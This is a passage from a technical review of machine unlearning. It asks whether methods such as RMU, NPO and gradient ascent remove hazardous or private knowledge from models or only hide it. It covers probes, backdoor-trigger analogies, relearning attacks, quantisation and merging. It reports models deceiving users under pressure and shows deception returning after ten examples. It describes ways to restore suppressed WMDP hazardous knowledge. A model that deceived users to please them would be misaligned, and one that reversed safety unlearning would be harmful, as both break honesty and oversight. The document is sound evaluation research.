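A stricter output test might catch this trick. A retrained control that has never seen an aeroplane also has to put aeroplanes in some other class, and it may not choose the same ones as the network with the deleted unit. However, the same researchers prove that a model can pass any output test whatsoever and still hold everything it knew. Let $f$ be the original model, with hidden features $h_f(x)$ for an input $x$. Let $g$ be a model that passes the test, for instance the control, with features $h_g(x)$ and output $Wh_g(x)$. Now build a third model that computes both sets of features but gives the old ones a weight of zero:

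$$\tilde g(x)=\begin{pmatrix}W & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}h_g(x)\\ h_f(x)\end{pmatrix}=W\,h_g(x)=g(x)$$

The outputs of $\tilde g$ equal those of $g$ on every input, so both get the same score on any measure that depends only on outputs, including accuracy, membership inference and distance from the control. But a linear probe on the hidden layer of $\tilde g$ can recover anything it could have recovered from $f$.

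The proof shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary unlearning produces one. The result matters more when the weights are public, because someone who downloads them can reconnect the unused features. If a company keeps the weights private and the outputs match the control's on every input, users can't reach those features.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show something similar in an ordinary trained network. They gave an image classifier a backdoor by adding a small trigger pattern and a false label to some of its training images, so that the trigger later made the model give that label. They then assumed that a defender had found only 10% of the poisoned images. In one layer, they removed the directions in which activations on those images differed most from activations on the other images. The attack's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the edit has a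 mathematical guarantee only for the layer it changes, and probes still found the trigger in earlier layers. The attack returned after one to ten steps of further training.

They argue that the way a model was computed can prove that it has forgotten a record. They built classifiers from fixed features plus a final layer that an exact formula calculates from sums over the training data. To delete a record, they subtract its share from the sums, solve the formula again and recheck the few later choices that might change. In all 2,400 deletion requests they tried, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error. However, when no feature came from training data, the model classified only 49% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With features from a large pretrained network it reached 98%, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the data that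 trained that network. A language model's features all come from training, so this method can't prove forgetting there, and inspecting the model is the remaining option.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is the usual tool for inspection. The researcher runs inputs through the model, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$P(\text{correct}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

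is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model itself doesn't change. Because the probe can only add up the activations with different weights, it can't do much computation of its own, and a high accuracy suggests that the layer already distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas used such probes to check whether random-label training had erased skills or only censored the output. They gave Llama 2 7B questions paired with possible answers and trained a probe on activations from the fifth-last layer to classify each pair as correct or incorrect. Most layers gave comparable results, except the very early and very late ones. The activation vectors often had more dimensions than there were training examples, so a probe could have memorised the examples. To prevent this, they penalised large weights and stopped training early, and they measured accuracy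 on separate test questions.

Probes worked about equally well before any fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on correct labels, and after fine-tuning on random labels. This held even on tasks where the model's own accuracy on new questions had fallen to 50%, so even the strongest forgetting in the experiments suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. If fine-tuning on correct labels hardly improved the probes, then the features they used were already there after pretraining, and it is not surprising that up to 1,000 examples with random labels failed to remove them.

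Li and colleagues got the opposite result for RMU, where probes did little better than chance. The two findings are compatible because a probe reads activations, while whether knowledge has been removed depends on the weights. A probe can find an answer at some layer only if the model has computed it by that layer. RMU's meaningless vector gives the later layers no useful input, so the model may never compute the answer and every probe may fail. But RMU training doesn't change those layers' weights, so whatever they store is still there.

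This explains why deleting a single direction, as in the essay *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, restores much of the hazardous knowledge. RMU's loss pulls activations on all hazardous text towards the same vector, so the disturbance lies largely along one direction. If $\hat d$ is that direction, scaled to length one, its removal changes the activations to

$$h' = h-(h\cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

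Once this noise is removed, the later layers can work as usual. Some of the knowledge didn't come back, which may mean that RMU also does some real damage, or that one direction doesn't capture all of the noise.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain something useful, but a failed probe is weaker evidence because it may only mean that the model's computation was interrupted earlier.

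### Two ways of hiding an answer

RMU is one of many unlearning methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined a collection of publicly released models from which other researchers had tried to remove the cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

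They work with individual neurons. In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward block contains thousands of them, and each has an activation $a_i(x)$, which depends on the input, and an output vector $w_i$, which doesn't. The block adds

$$\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

to the running vector that passes from layer to layer and finally determines the next token. A neuron thus always pushes in the same direction (or its exact opposite), and the input only decides how hard. This makes it possible to compare an unlearned model with the original neuron by neuron and see which pushes have changed.

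The detailed numbers come from a Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). It describes two ways of scoring the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. In the usual method, the model picks A, B, C or D, and some unlearned models scored close to 25%. The other method drops the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. With this method, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

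That count is another output test, and it belongs with the format effects that Ye and colleagues found. It also has no control. The questions are ones the original model got right, and a model that had never read about hacking would probably also get more than a quarter of them right, through general knowledge and common sense. This is unlikely to explain a majority in 14 models, but nobody knows how much to subtract from the count.

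The internal evidence is more direct. According to 新智元, the unlearned models hid answers in two main ways.

In one group, the topic acts as a trigger. When the model reads text about cybersecurity, something disrupts its internal computation, and it can't work out the answer. It functions normally on other topics. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, and RMU's noise has the same form. For two methods called K-FADE and CUT, they found that activations on cybersecurity questions had shifted in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

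This is perhaps the best evidence in the study, because the intervention can't have supplied the answers. It removes the same single direction from the activations for every question, and one direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so they must have come from the weights. The result also suggests that the count of 14 is too low. These models ranked the right answer first on only 32% to 47% of questions. If the two sets of figures refer to the same questions, K-FADE and CUT were among the nine models that passed the ranking test, even though they still contained the knowledge.

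In the other group, which includes models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand further training), the disruption comes late in the network. The right answer seems to form around the middle layers, but other answers overtake it shortly before the output. This is partly due to a set of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made their activations 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with TAR. Each neuron always pushes in the same direction, so this looks much more like a general push on the output than a change to particular facts. It is also consistent with losses that depend only on output probabilities, since a few strong pushes near the output are enough to lower those probabilities.

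A probe in the middle layers should succeed when the model computes the answer and then blocks it, but it may fail when a trigger stops the model from computing the answer, even though the weights hold just as much knowledge. The methods that seemed most successful by the usual multiple-choice score belonged to the trigger group, so ranking methods by WMDP accuracy, or even by probe accuracy, may favor those that install the best trigger.

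In the experiment that the press account's headline refers to, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. They did this in several of the models, and some of the suppressed answers became the models' top answers again. By itself, this is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived than the removal of a direction, because the restored neurons come from a model that knew the answers and could have brought some of that knowledge with them. But their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The few dozen restored neurons therefore probably did not hold the answers to many questions, and were more likely part of the mechanism that blocked those answers.

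The study can't show that hazardous knowledge always survives unlearning, because its finding covers only "most of the methods we tested" and every model came from an attempt at the same task. For some models, the ranking test and the interventions may both have recovered little. That would be consistent with the knowledge having been removed, with severe damage to the model, or with the knowledge being hidden in a third way.

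### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Shone and Dunlap looked for the particular mechanism in each model. Others have tried to summarise how much a model's internals have changed overall, hoping that the amount of change will distinguish suppression from removal. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a 2026 ICML paper, applies this approach to six unlearning methods and two language models. Its four main measures each compare the original model with a later version on the same inputs.

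Two of the measures use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between that direction in the original model and in the changed one, so a value near 1 means the direction has barely changed. PCA shift is how far the average activation has moved along that direction.

The third measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement of the activations. Suppose the rows of a matrix $X$ are one model's activations on $n$ inputs, and the rows of $Y$ are another model's activations on the same inputs, both with their averages subtracted. Then $XX^\top$ is an $n\times n$ table of how similar each pair of inputs looks to the first model, $YY^\top$ is the same table for the second, and

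$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

measures how well the two tables agree. It is 1 if they are the same apart from an overall scale. If both models treat photographs of cats and dogs as similar and photographs of ships as different, CKA will be high even if the two use different neurons to do so.

The fourth, Fisher information, measures how much a small change to each weight would change the model's predictions. For weight $\theta_i$, it is the average squared gradient of the log-probability, $\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\partial\theta_i)^2\big]$. If unlearning leaves the pattern of these values across the weights mostly intact, the model still depends on the same weights as before.

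The paper sorts forgetting by two questions. Forgetting is reversible if a short period of further training restores the original behaviour, and it is catastrophic if the model's general performance collapses. Together these give four regimes:

| | General performance survives | General performance collapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | The model seems to forget only the target, but the target comes back | The model seems ruined, but both the target and its other abilities come back |
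| **Irreversible** | The target stays gone and the rest still works | The target stays gone because the model is badly damaged |

The two reversible regimes are the reason to examine a model's internals. A model can produce gibberish while its activations keep most of their original structure, in which case it has lost far less than its low scores suggest. People who ask for unlearning want the bottom left regime, which the paper describes as exceptionally hard to reach. It identifies only one case that seemed to qualify. A loss counts as "irreversible" here if the training that the researchers tried did not reverse it, so more recovery training might still do so.

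A more basic problem with using distance from the original model as a sign of removal is that it only measures how much the model changed. Unlearning can change a model a lot by badly damaging it, and a good unlearned model might change very little if the forget set had only a small influence on the original. Judging whether the change is the right one requires a control.

### What the probe learns for itself

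The main objection to linear probes also comes from the lack of a control. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it may learn the task from them instead of detecting knowledge in the model. Any good language model's activations reflect word meaning, sentence structure and similarities between things. Given 1,000 labelled examples of entailment, a probe might combine these general features into a fair entailment classifier, even on a model that never learned entailment. The high probe accuracy that Zhang, Choshen and Andreas found would then partly reflect the probe's training labels.

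The objection is stronger for skills than for isolated facts. A probe trained on questions about some authors can't learn from those questions which prize a different author won. If it picks the right prize for a new author, the model must still contain at least some information about the answer. For a skill or a category, the training and test examples have a lot in common, and a probe can learn what they share.

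Experiments on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times, give an idea of how large the effect can be. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used seven methods to make a network trained on CIFAR-10 forget one of its ten classes, and they also trained controls without that class. They then froze each network, replaced its last layer with a new one, called a probe, and trained the probe on all ten classes with their true labels. If the network no longer has features that set the forgotten class apart, the probe should do badly on that class.

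| Network | Its own accuracy on the forgotten class | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class | Excess over the control | Probe accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 53.1 points | 98.1% |
| Retrained control | 0% | 45.1% | 0 | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.9 | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 4.2 | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 25.1 | 97.4% |
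| POUR-D | 0% | 70.2% | 25.1 | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 29.5 | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 38.2 | 98.1% |

When applied to the control, which had never trained on the forgotten class, the probe still identified 45.1% of that class's images. Guessing among ten classes would identify about 10%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a forgotten class resembles the retained classes, so features learned for those classes partly describe it too. The objection is therefore right about the raw numbers. A probe accuracy of 45% here is not evidence that the network retains anything about the forgotten class, and zero would be the wrong target for unlearning.

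But the objection can't explain the whole result. Four methods left networks that never, or almost never, identified the forgotten class correctly and that kept nearly all of their accuracy elsewhere, yet the probe scored 25 to 38 points higher on them than on the control. The probe had the same labels and training in each case, so the difference must come from the networks. With POUR-P, the difference is 72% of the gap between the original and the control. POUR-P is closely related to deleting the output unit, since it changes only the last layer of features before the output.

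The excess is approximate, because the table has only one control and probe accuracy varies between training runs and with how long the probe trains. UNSIR's nine points can't be interpreted, because the network was so badly damaged that the probe got only 24% on the classes the network was supposed to keep. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend training several controls from different random starting points and comparing probe scores at every layer. They call the distance from the controls' average the ProbeGap. A score well above the controls' range means that the method hid the data instead of removing it. A score well below it means that the method erased more than retraining would have, which can reveal what someone asked to delete.

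SCRUB seems to have reached the target, with a probe accuracy less than one point above the control's, but it still differed from a retrained network by other measures. Yong and colleagues trained ten controls, whose CKA with one another on images of the forgotten class was usually between 0.78 and 0.84. SCRUB's average CKA with the controls was 0.52, lower than the original network's 0.58. On the classes it was meant to keep, its average activation had, if anything, moved roughly opposite to the direction that retraining produces. These differences don't mean that SCRUB retained hidden knowledge of the class, since a network can also differ from a control because it is damaged or because it arranges the same knowledge unusually. For judging removal, the more relevant measure is how much more can be read from the network than from the control.

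Information that a probe can read does not always return easily with further training. Amnesiac had the second-largest excess, but in a small relearning test it was the only method that did not recover the class within the time allowed. SSD and POUR-D recovered it sooner than the controls learned it. Further training is a different attack from probing, which measures what someone with labels for the task can read at one layer.

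### What this means for language models

*Erased, but Not Gone* studies small image classifiers, so its 45% figure doesn't predict what a probe would score on a language model that had never acquired a given skill. It does show that a comparison with such a model is missing from the work of Zhang, Choshen and Andreas. They compared probe accuracy with that of the original and fine-tuned models. This shows that random-label training changed little, but not whether the probe found existing knowledge or learned the task itself, since a probe doing either would score well on both models. Only a control could show how much of the skill was there to begin with, and nobody is likely to pretrain a language model on text with every example of entailment removed.

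For facts, researchers can compare an unlearned model with a control that trained without the forget set. TOFU and MUSE already include such controls, so a researcher could run the same probe on both models and report the difference. Where no control exists, as with WMDP, interventions such as removing a direction are more convincing than probes because they involve no training on the answers. A control would still help show how many of the recovered answers a model could have worked out without the forget set.

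Only the excess over a control counts as evidence that the forget set's influence survives. Whether an excess of zero is good enough depends on what the control learned from the rest of its training data. In the backdoor experiment, the defender had found a tenth of the poisoned images. The trigger still worked 76% to 100% of the time on a network retrained without them, because the other nine tenths were in its training data. An unlearned network could match that control exactly and be just as dangerous.

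## How later training, compression and context bring knowledge back

When an unlearned model gives a forgotten answer again after further training, either the answer was still in its weights or the training taught it again. Many early relearning tests couldn't distinguish between the two because they used the forget set itself for training. Researchers took quick recovery as evidence that the knowledge had survived, but they had no retrained control to show how quickly a model without that knowledge would learn the same material. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points to an earlier test in which a model was retrained on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked some questions that those books answer.

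For knowledge from pretraining, a retrained control is too expensive, so researchers have looked for training data that can't supply the missing answers.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the answer if the mutual information between them is zero:

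$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

If the unlearned weights held no information about the right year, even a perfect analysis of them would give no clue to it. Nobody can calculate how much information remains in a real model, but an attack that reliably recovers such answers shows that some does.

One attack requires a set of independent facts. Researchers make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help predict the year of another, so if unlearning had removed every date, retraining on 628 of them would not improve the model's accuracy on the other 157. If its accuracy does improve, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

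Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts. Three came from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions divided so that the retraining and test questions never shared a subject area, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. The fourth was a list of random birth years for invented people, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and their main results cover models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. They report a recovery rate:

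$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy, so the rate would be above zero even if no knowledge came back. If the original model scored 75%, a rate of 88% would correspond to a score of 66%, which is still most of the knowledge (41 of the 50 points above chance). Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the dates so forcefully that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, accuracy on the held-out dates was still high after retraining.

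Deeb and Roger ran a proper control only for the birthdays, where they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of them. That model's best score was 31.2%, so the retraining itself taught almost nothing about the held-out birthdays. The original model in the denominator can't serve as this control because it knows the facts. For the other three sets, the conclusion therefore depends on the facts being independent. Independence is easy to accept for dates but less certain for WMDP, where a better grasp of general biology could help with many questions at once.

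On the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers fell below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, the never-trained model's score of 31.2% would amount to a recovery rate of about 31%, so these two methods would have come close to the result expected from complete removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. They tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, however, and invented birthdays differ from historical dates in other ways too. Famous dates appear in many documents and wordings during pretraining, while each birthday appeared only in a small fine-tuning set. Whatever the cause, a method that does well on TOFU and similar benchmarks, which also add their facts by fine-tuning, may do much worse on knowledge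 from pretraining.

Retraining on some facts might fail to bring back others if the model hid each one separately. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that had to hide facts selectively. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then used only the second half to unlearn some of those birthdays while keeping others of the same kind, so the knowledge was sure to remain in the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. This suggests that the test can detect quite selective hiding, but Deeb and Roger expect it to miss facts hidden in different parts of a model. The test doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practising one part really does help with the rest.

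A commenter on the essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* objected that the test might be too strict. Even a perfect removal of everything about Harry Potter could leave a gap whose shape lets a little related training restore the knowledge. A reply pointed out that an attacker could exploit such a gap too. The objection is also weak for arbitrary facts. If the shape of the gap is enough to determine that an event happened in 1948, the weights still carry information about the date, so the method hasn't removed it by the definition above.

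### Recovery from loosely related text

The attacker in this test already knows most of the forgotten facts. Hu and colleagues studied attackers who know less, and in some experiments they trained the model on ordinary public information.

They first used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten TOFU authors. For each author, they picked one book and retrained the model only on material that never mentioned its title. When asked to continue a list of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's best-known books, the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", while the retrained one correctly gave "Le Petit Sultan". In a similar experiment, a model recovered the name Hermione Granger after retraining on Harry Potter text that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against models that had undergone little unlearning, and less often against models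 that had undergone more. More retraining didn't always help the attacker, as success on TOFU fell again after about 40 retraining steps.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues tested whether retraining could restore exact wording. They trained a Llama 2 model to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then made it unlearn the excerpt. Next, they retrained it on general descriptions of the main characters, written by GPT-4, which contained no text from the excerpt. They gave the model the first half of 15 80-word passages and scored the overlap between its continuations and the original text from 0 to 1. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.19, and retraining raised it to 0.78. With NPO, the score fell to 0.03 and rose to 0.72 after retraining. The main results include no retrained control, but it seems unlikely that a model could work out a novelist's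 exact sentences from a description of the characters.

Their experiment on hazardous knowledge needs a control much more. After unlearning the WMDP material, they retrained the models on general paragraphs based on public articles, such as introductory information about influenza. GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. The five versions unlearned by different methods scored between 1.06 and 2.19, and retraining raised them to between 4.97 and 6.2. But in the example Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model's answer is close to gibberish, and the judge rewards relevance. Any training that made the model fluent again would therefore raise its score, even if it restored no hazardous facts. Three of the five retrained models also scored higher than the original, so recovery can't be the whole explanation. In the printed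 example, the original had refused part of the request, and retraining may have made the model less likely to refuse.

To see why related text might restore unlearned knowledge, Hu and colleagues built a small artificial case. They trained a model to memorise long lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", and made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". Although "Mark" appeared nowhere in this data, it became more probable as "Anthony" did. The longest retraining brought the pair back in 100% of tests when it had occurred seven times in each original list, 97% when it had occurred five times, 23% for three and zero for one. The losses used for unlearning lower the probability of each word but don't break the link between them, so restoring one word can restore the other.

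### Shared topic or shared sentence structure

A 2025 paper on BLUR, a benchmark from some of the same researchers, concluded that related topics bring knowledge back. Yoon and colleagues found that the comparison was flawed because BLUR's sets of retraining text differed in size, so a model got more updates from some sets than from others in one pass through the data. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared.

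They then tested whether the topic or the form of the retraining questions mattered. Retraining on TOFU questions about other authors' full names had brought back forgotten names after a few updates. This time, they retrained the model on different questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on these questions restored nothing, even though they contained the forgotten names. NPO and a third method, SCRUB, showed the same tendency.

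This experiment does have a retrained control with the same recovery budget. Yoon and colleagues gave both retraining sets to a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, and it produced none of those authors' names at any checkpoint, up to 47 steps.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the names' return to the words around them. A typical answer begins "The full name of the author is", and many answers in the forget set repeat this pattern. Unlearning lowered the probability of the pattern more than that of the names themselves. Training on other authors made the pattern probable again, and the names came back with it. To test this explanation, Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning. The model then had no single pattern to suppress, its loss rose about equally on the surrounding words and on the names, and after 50 steps of unlearning no names came back.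 This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the supposed cause also changed the outcome.

Sentence structure may not explain every case. Yoon and colleagues measure similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. On this measure, Latin filler text is about as similar to a set of Harry Potter questions (0.18) as English text about Harry Potter is (0.19). In their rerun of BLUR, training on the filler restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as training on the English text did, which they attribute to the similar scores. But both scores are low, and a simpler reading is that almost any training partly undid the unlearning in this case. The rerun also had no control, so some of the improvement may be a damaged model becoming fluent again.

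The evidence for structure is strong for facts that share a rigid format, and it fits the other results. Deeb and Roger's retraining questions have the same format as their test questions, which may be one reason their attack works so well. In the experiment with first names, English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, but Japanese text ending in the same name did so only 9% of the time. Yoon and colleagues report that Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, also found that training on unrelated topics can bring knowledge back.

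### When the target is a behaviour

The same problem arises when developers want a model to lose a habit but keep all its knowledge. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied models that know the right answer but give a wrong one under pressure. For example, the reasoning model QwQ-32B knows where Concorde was assembled, but when instructed to please the user, it agreed with a user who named the wrong place.

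Tang and Khanna asked each question twice, once neutrally and once with instructions that rewarded a false answer. A question went into the forget set only if the model answered truthfully in the neutral case and deceptively in the other. Most of the questions involved a user with a mistaken belief, and the rest gave the model a role with a reason to misstate something. This produced 2,760 examples for QwQ-32B and 1,359 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size. They trained on 500 of these examples and tested on questions outside the training set.

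NPO, which only makes the deceptive answer less probable, reduced deception on the R1 model from 50.4% to 25.0% of cases. Training the model to give its own neutral answer even under pressure reduced it to 2.5% on the R1 model, and from 66.6% to 0.7% on QwQ. But the neutral answers came from a model that had never seen the instructions, so the training also taught the models to ignore instructions in general. Each model now kept only two of 30 harmless secrets, such as a surprise, down from 27 and 28. Compliance with ordinary instructions, such as formatting rules, fell from 94.2% to 74.8% on QwQ and from 82.4% to 54.8% on the R1 model. Role-play, fiction and games were unaffected. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge showed none of this damage because they don't include such instructions.

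Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT, avoids most of it. It trains the model on answers that begin by acknowledging the pressure and declining to give in to it, and on ordinary instruction-following tasks. Deception fell to 1.0% on QwQ, which kept 28 of the secrets, and to 2.5% on the R1 model, which kept 25. But both models also became less willing to accept correct suggestions from users.

Training on just ten examples brought back most of the deception. The table shows the share of deceptive answers on other questions. These figures come from automatic answer matching, so they differ slightly from the ones above, which a judge model checked.

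| Model and method | Before retraining | After ten examples from the forget set | After ten examples from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, trained on neutral answers | 1.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| R1 model, trained on neutral answers | 4.9% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| R1 model, PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The original models scored 71.1% and 63.1% on these questions, so the R1 model ended up more deceptive than it was before unlearning. That excess must be new learning, and the ten examples do teach deception directly. Tang and Khanna had no control model retrained without the behaviour. They instead gave the original models ten deceptive examples and looked at questions those models had previously answered truthfully. QwQ became deceptive on 44% of these and the R1 model on 31%. The unlearned models were deceptive more often than that, which suggests that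 part of the old behaviour had survived. But the comparison is rough, because the original models are probably harder to make lie on questions where they had already resisted pressure.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the knowledge survived unlearning. The models still detected the pressure, but a shift in their late layers counteracted its effect. A few updates can cancel such a shift. Tang and Khanna made the removal withstand an attack using ten examples by simulating the attack during unlearning, but this made the models use their instructions even less.

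### What compression undoes

Some operations bring knowledge back without any training data. Companies and hobbyists routinely *quantise* models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can reverse unlearning. In the simplest form of quantisation, every weight $w$ in a block moves to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

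$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the block is 200, the step $\Delta$ is 25 with four bits and about 1.6 with eight. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 4. With four bits, both values round to 0 and the change is lost, but with eight they round to about 3.1 and 4.7. A small change $\delta$ alters the rounded weight with a probability of about $\delta/\Delta$, which here is 4% with four bits and 64% with eight. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to avoid damaging the model, so the compressed unlearned model can end up almost identical to the compressed original.

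Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on MUSE. The table gives the scores for reciting the forgotten news articles and for answering questions about them, before and after compression to four bits. To protect other abilities, two of the methods train on the retain set, and the other two use a KL term, which keeps the model's word probabilities on that set close to the original's.

| Model | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 4 bits | Answers, full precision | Answers, 4 bits |
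|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained control | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 14.1 | 33.8 | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
| NPO with KL term | 16.6 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 53.7 |

The control's scores hardly changed under the same compression, so compression doesn't raise these scores by itself. Rounding also can't teach a model anything about BBC articles. This result is therefore some of the clearest evidence that unlearning had left the knowledge in the weights. With eight bits, the scores stayed close to those at full precision, as the formula predicts. Two more advanced four-bit methods gave much the same results as simple rounding.

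The study reports that methods which protect other abilities leave 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after compression to four bits. The 83% needs careful reading because, in the worked example, the researchers compare the compressed unlearned model with the compressed original, which has lost some of its ability to recite. Measured against the original at full precision, the recovery is smaller. For example, after compression, NPO with retain training recites the news almost as well as the compressed original (33.2 against 34.2), but its score is only a little over half of the 58.4 the original scores at full precision.

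Gradient ascent and NPO ruined the full-precision model when nothing protected its other abilities. Compression left the gradient ascent scores at zero but partly restored everything NPO had removed. For NPO, the retain score rose from zero to 27.9, and recitation of the forgotten articles rose from zero to 16.2.

The obvious remedy is to change the weights more, at the risk of more damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this only in the parts of the network that seemed most relevant to the forget set. On the Harry Potter books, a model treated with NPO and retain training then reproduced none of the text after compression, compared with a score of 66.0 without the remedy. But when combined with gradient ascent, the remedy reduced the score on a test of factual knowledge from 9.1 to zero. The researchers describe it as very sensitive to its settings.

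Later methods seem to do better, which suggests that the large rebound Zhang, Wang and colleagues found isn't inevitable. Barros (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, leaves the original weights alone and puts the whole change into small added matrices (LoRA). This concentrates the change, which helps it survive rounding. On MUSE, forgetting stayed strong at four bits. In one case the privacy score, which measures distance from the retrained control and should be near zero, improved from −25.68 to −5.86. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested a compressed control alongside its own method, MASC. After compression, MASC's recitation score on the news articles rose by 4.69 points to 5.79, and its answer score rose by 9.43 points to 28.80. Both remained below the control's 20.06 and 35.35. Compression therefore still undid part of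 the change, and a recitation score so far below the control's might make it possible to tell what the model had unlearned.

Unlearning that survives compression can still be undone by further training. Hu and colleagues show that retraining can reverse unlearning done through LoRA. They conclude that this kind of unlearning is particularly easy to reverse, but their scores don't clearly support that comparison. Models unlearned through LoRA returned to between 5.1 and 5.2 out of 10, no higher than most of those unlearned by updating all the weights. Compression removes changes that are small relative to the rounding step, while retraining can reverse even large changes if they only block an answer.

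### Customer fine-tuning and merging

Companies that offer fine-tuning let customers train a model on their own data, usually for purposes unrelated to what it unlearned. Experiments with attackers don't show how often this brings knowledge back by accident. The nearest evidence comes from Tang and Khanna, who trained unlearned models for 100 steps on honest answers to neutral questions. Deception barely changed in the versions they tested, at 2.2% on QwQ and 5.8% on the R1 model. Ten steps on deceptive examples had been enough to restore the behaviour, so what the examples taught mattered more than the number of steps.

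That is only partly reassuring, because the honest answers reinforced the behaviour that unlearning was supposed to produce, and a customer's data may not. Yoon and colleagues point out that a company could reject training data on a sensitive topic but would struggle to spot harmless data that resembles the forgotten material only in structure. A customer who trains a model to fill in standard forms could provide such data without knowing it.

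Merging is another ordinary operation. Developers combine models that share an ancestor by averaging their weights, to get the strengths of each. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_u$ the unlearned ones, an equal merge of the two gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_u-\theta_0)$$

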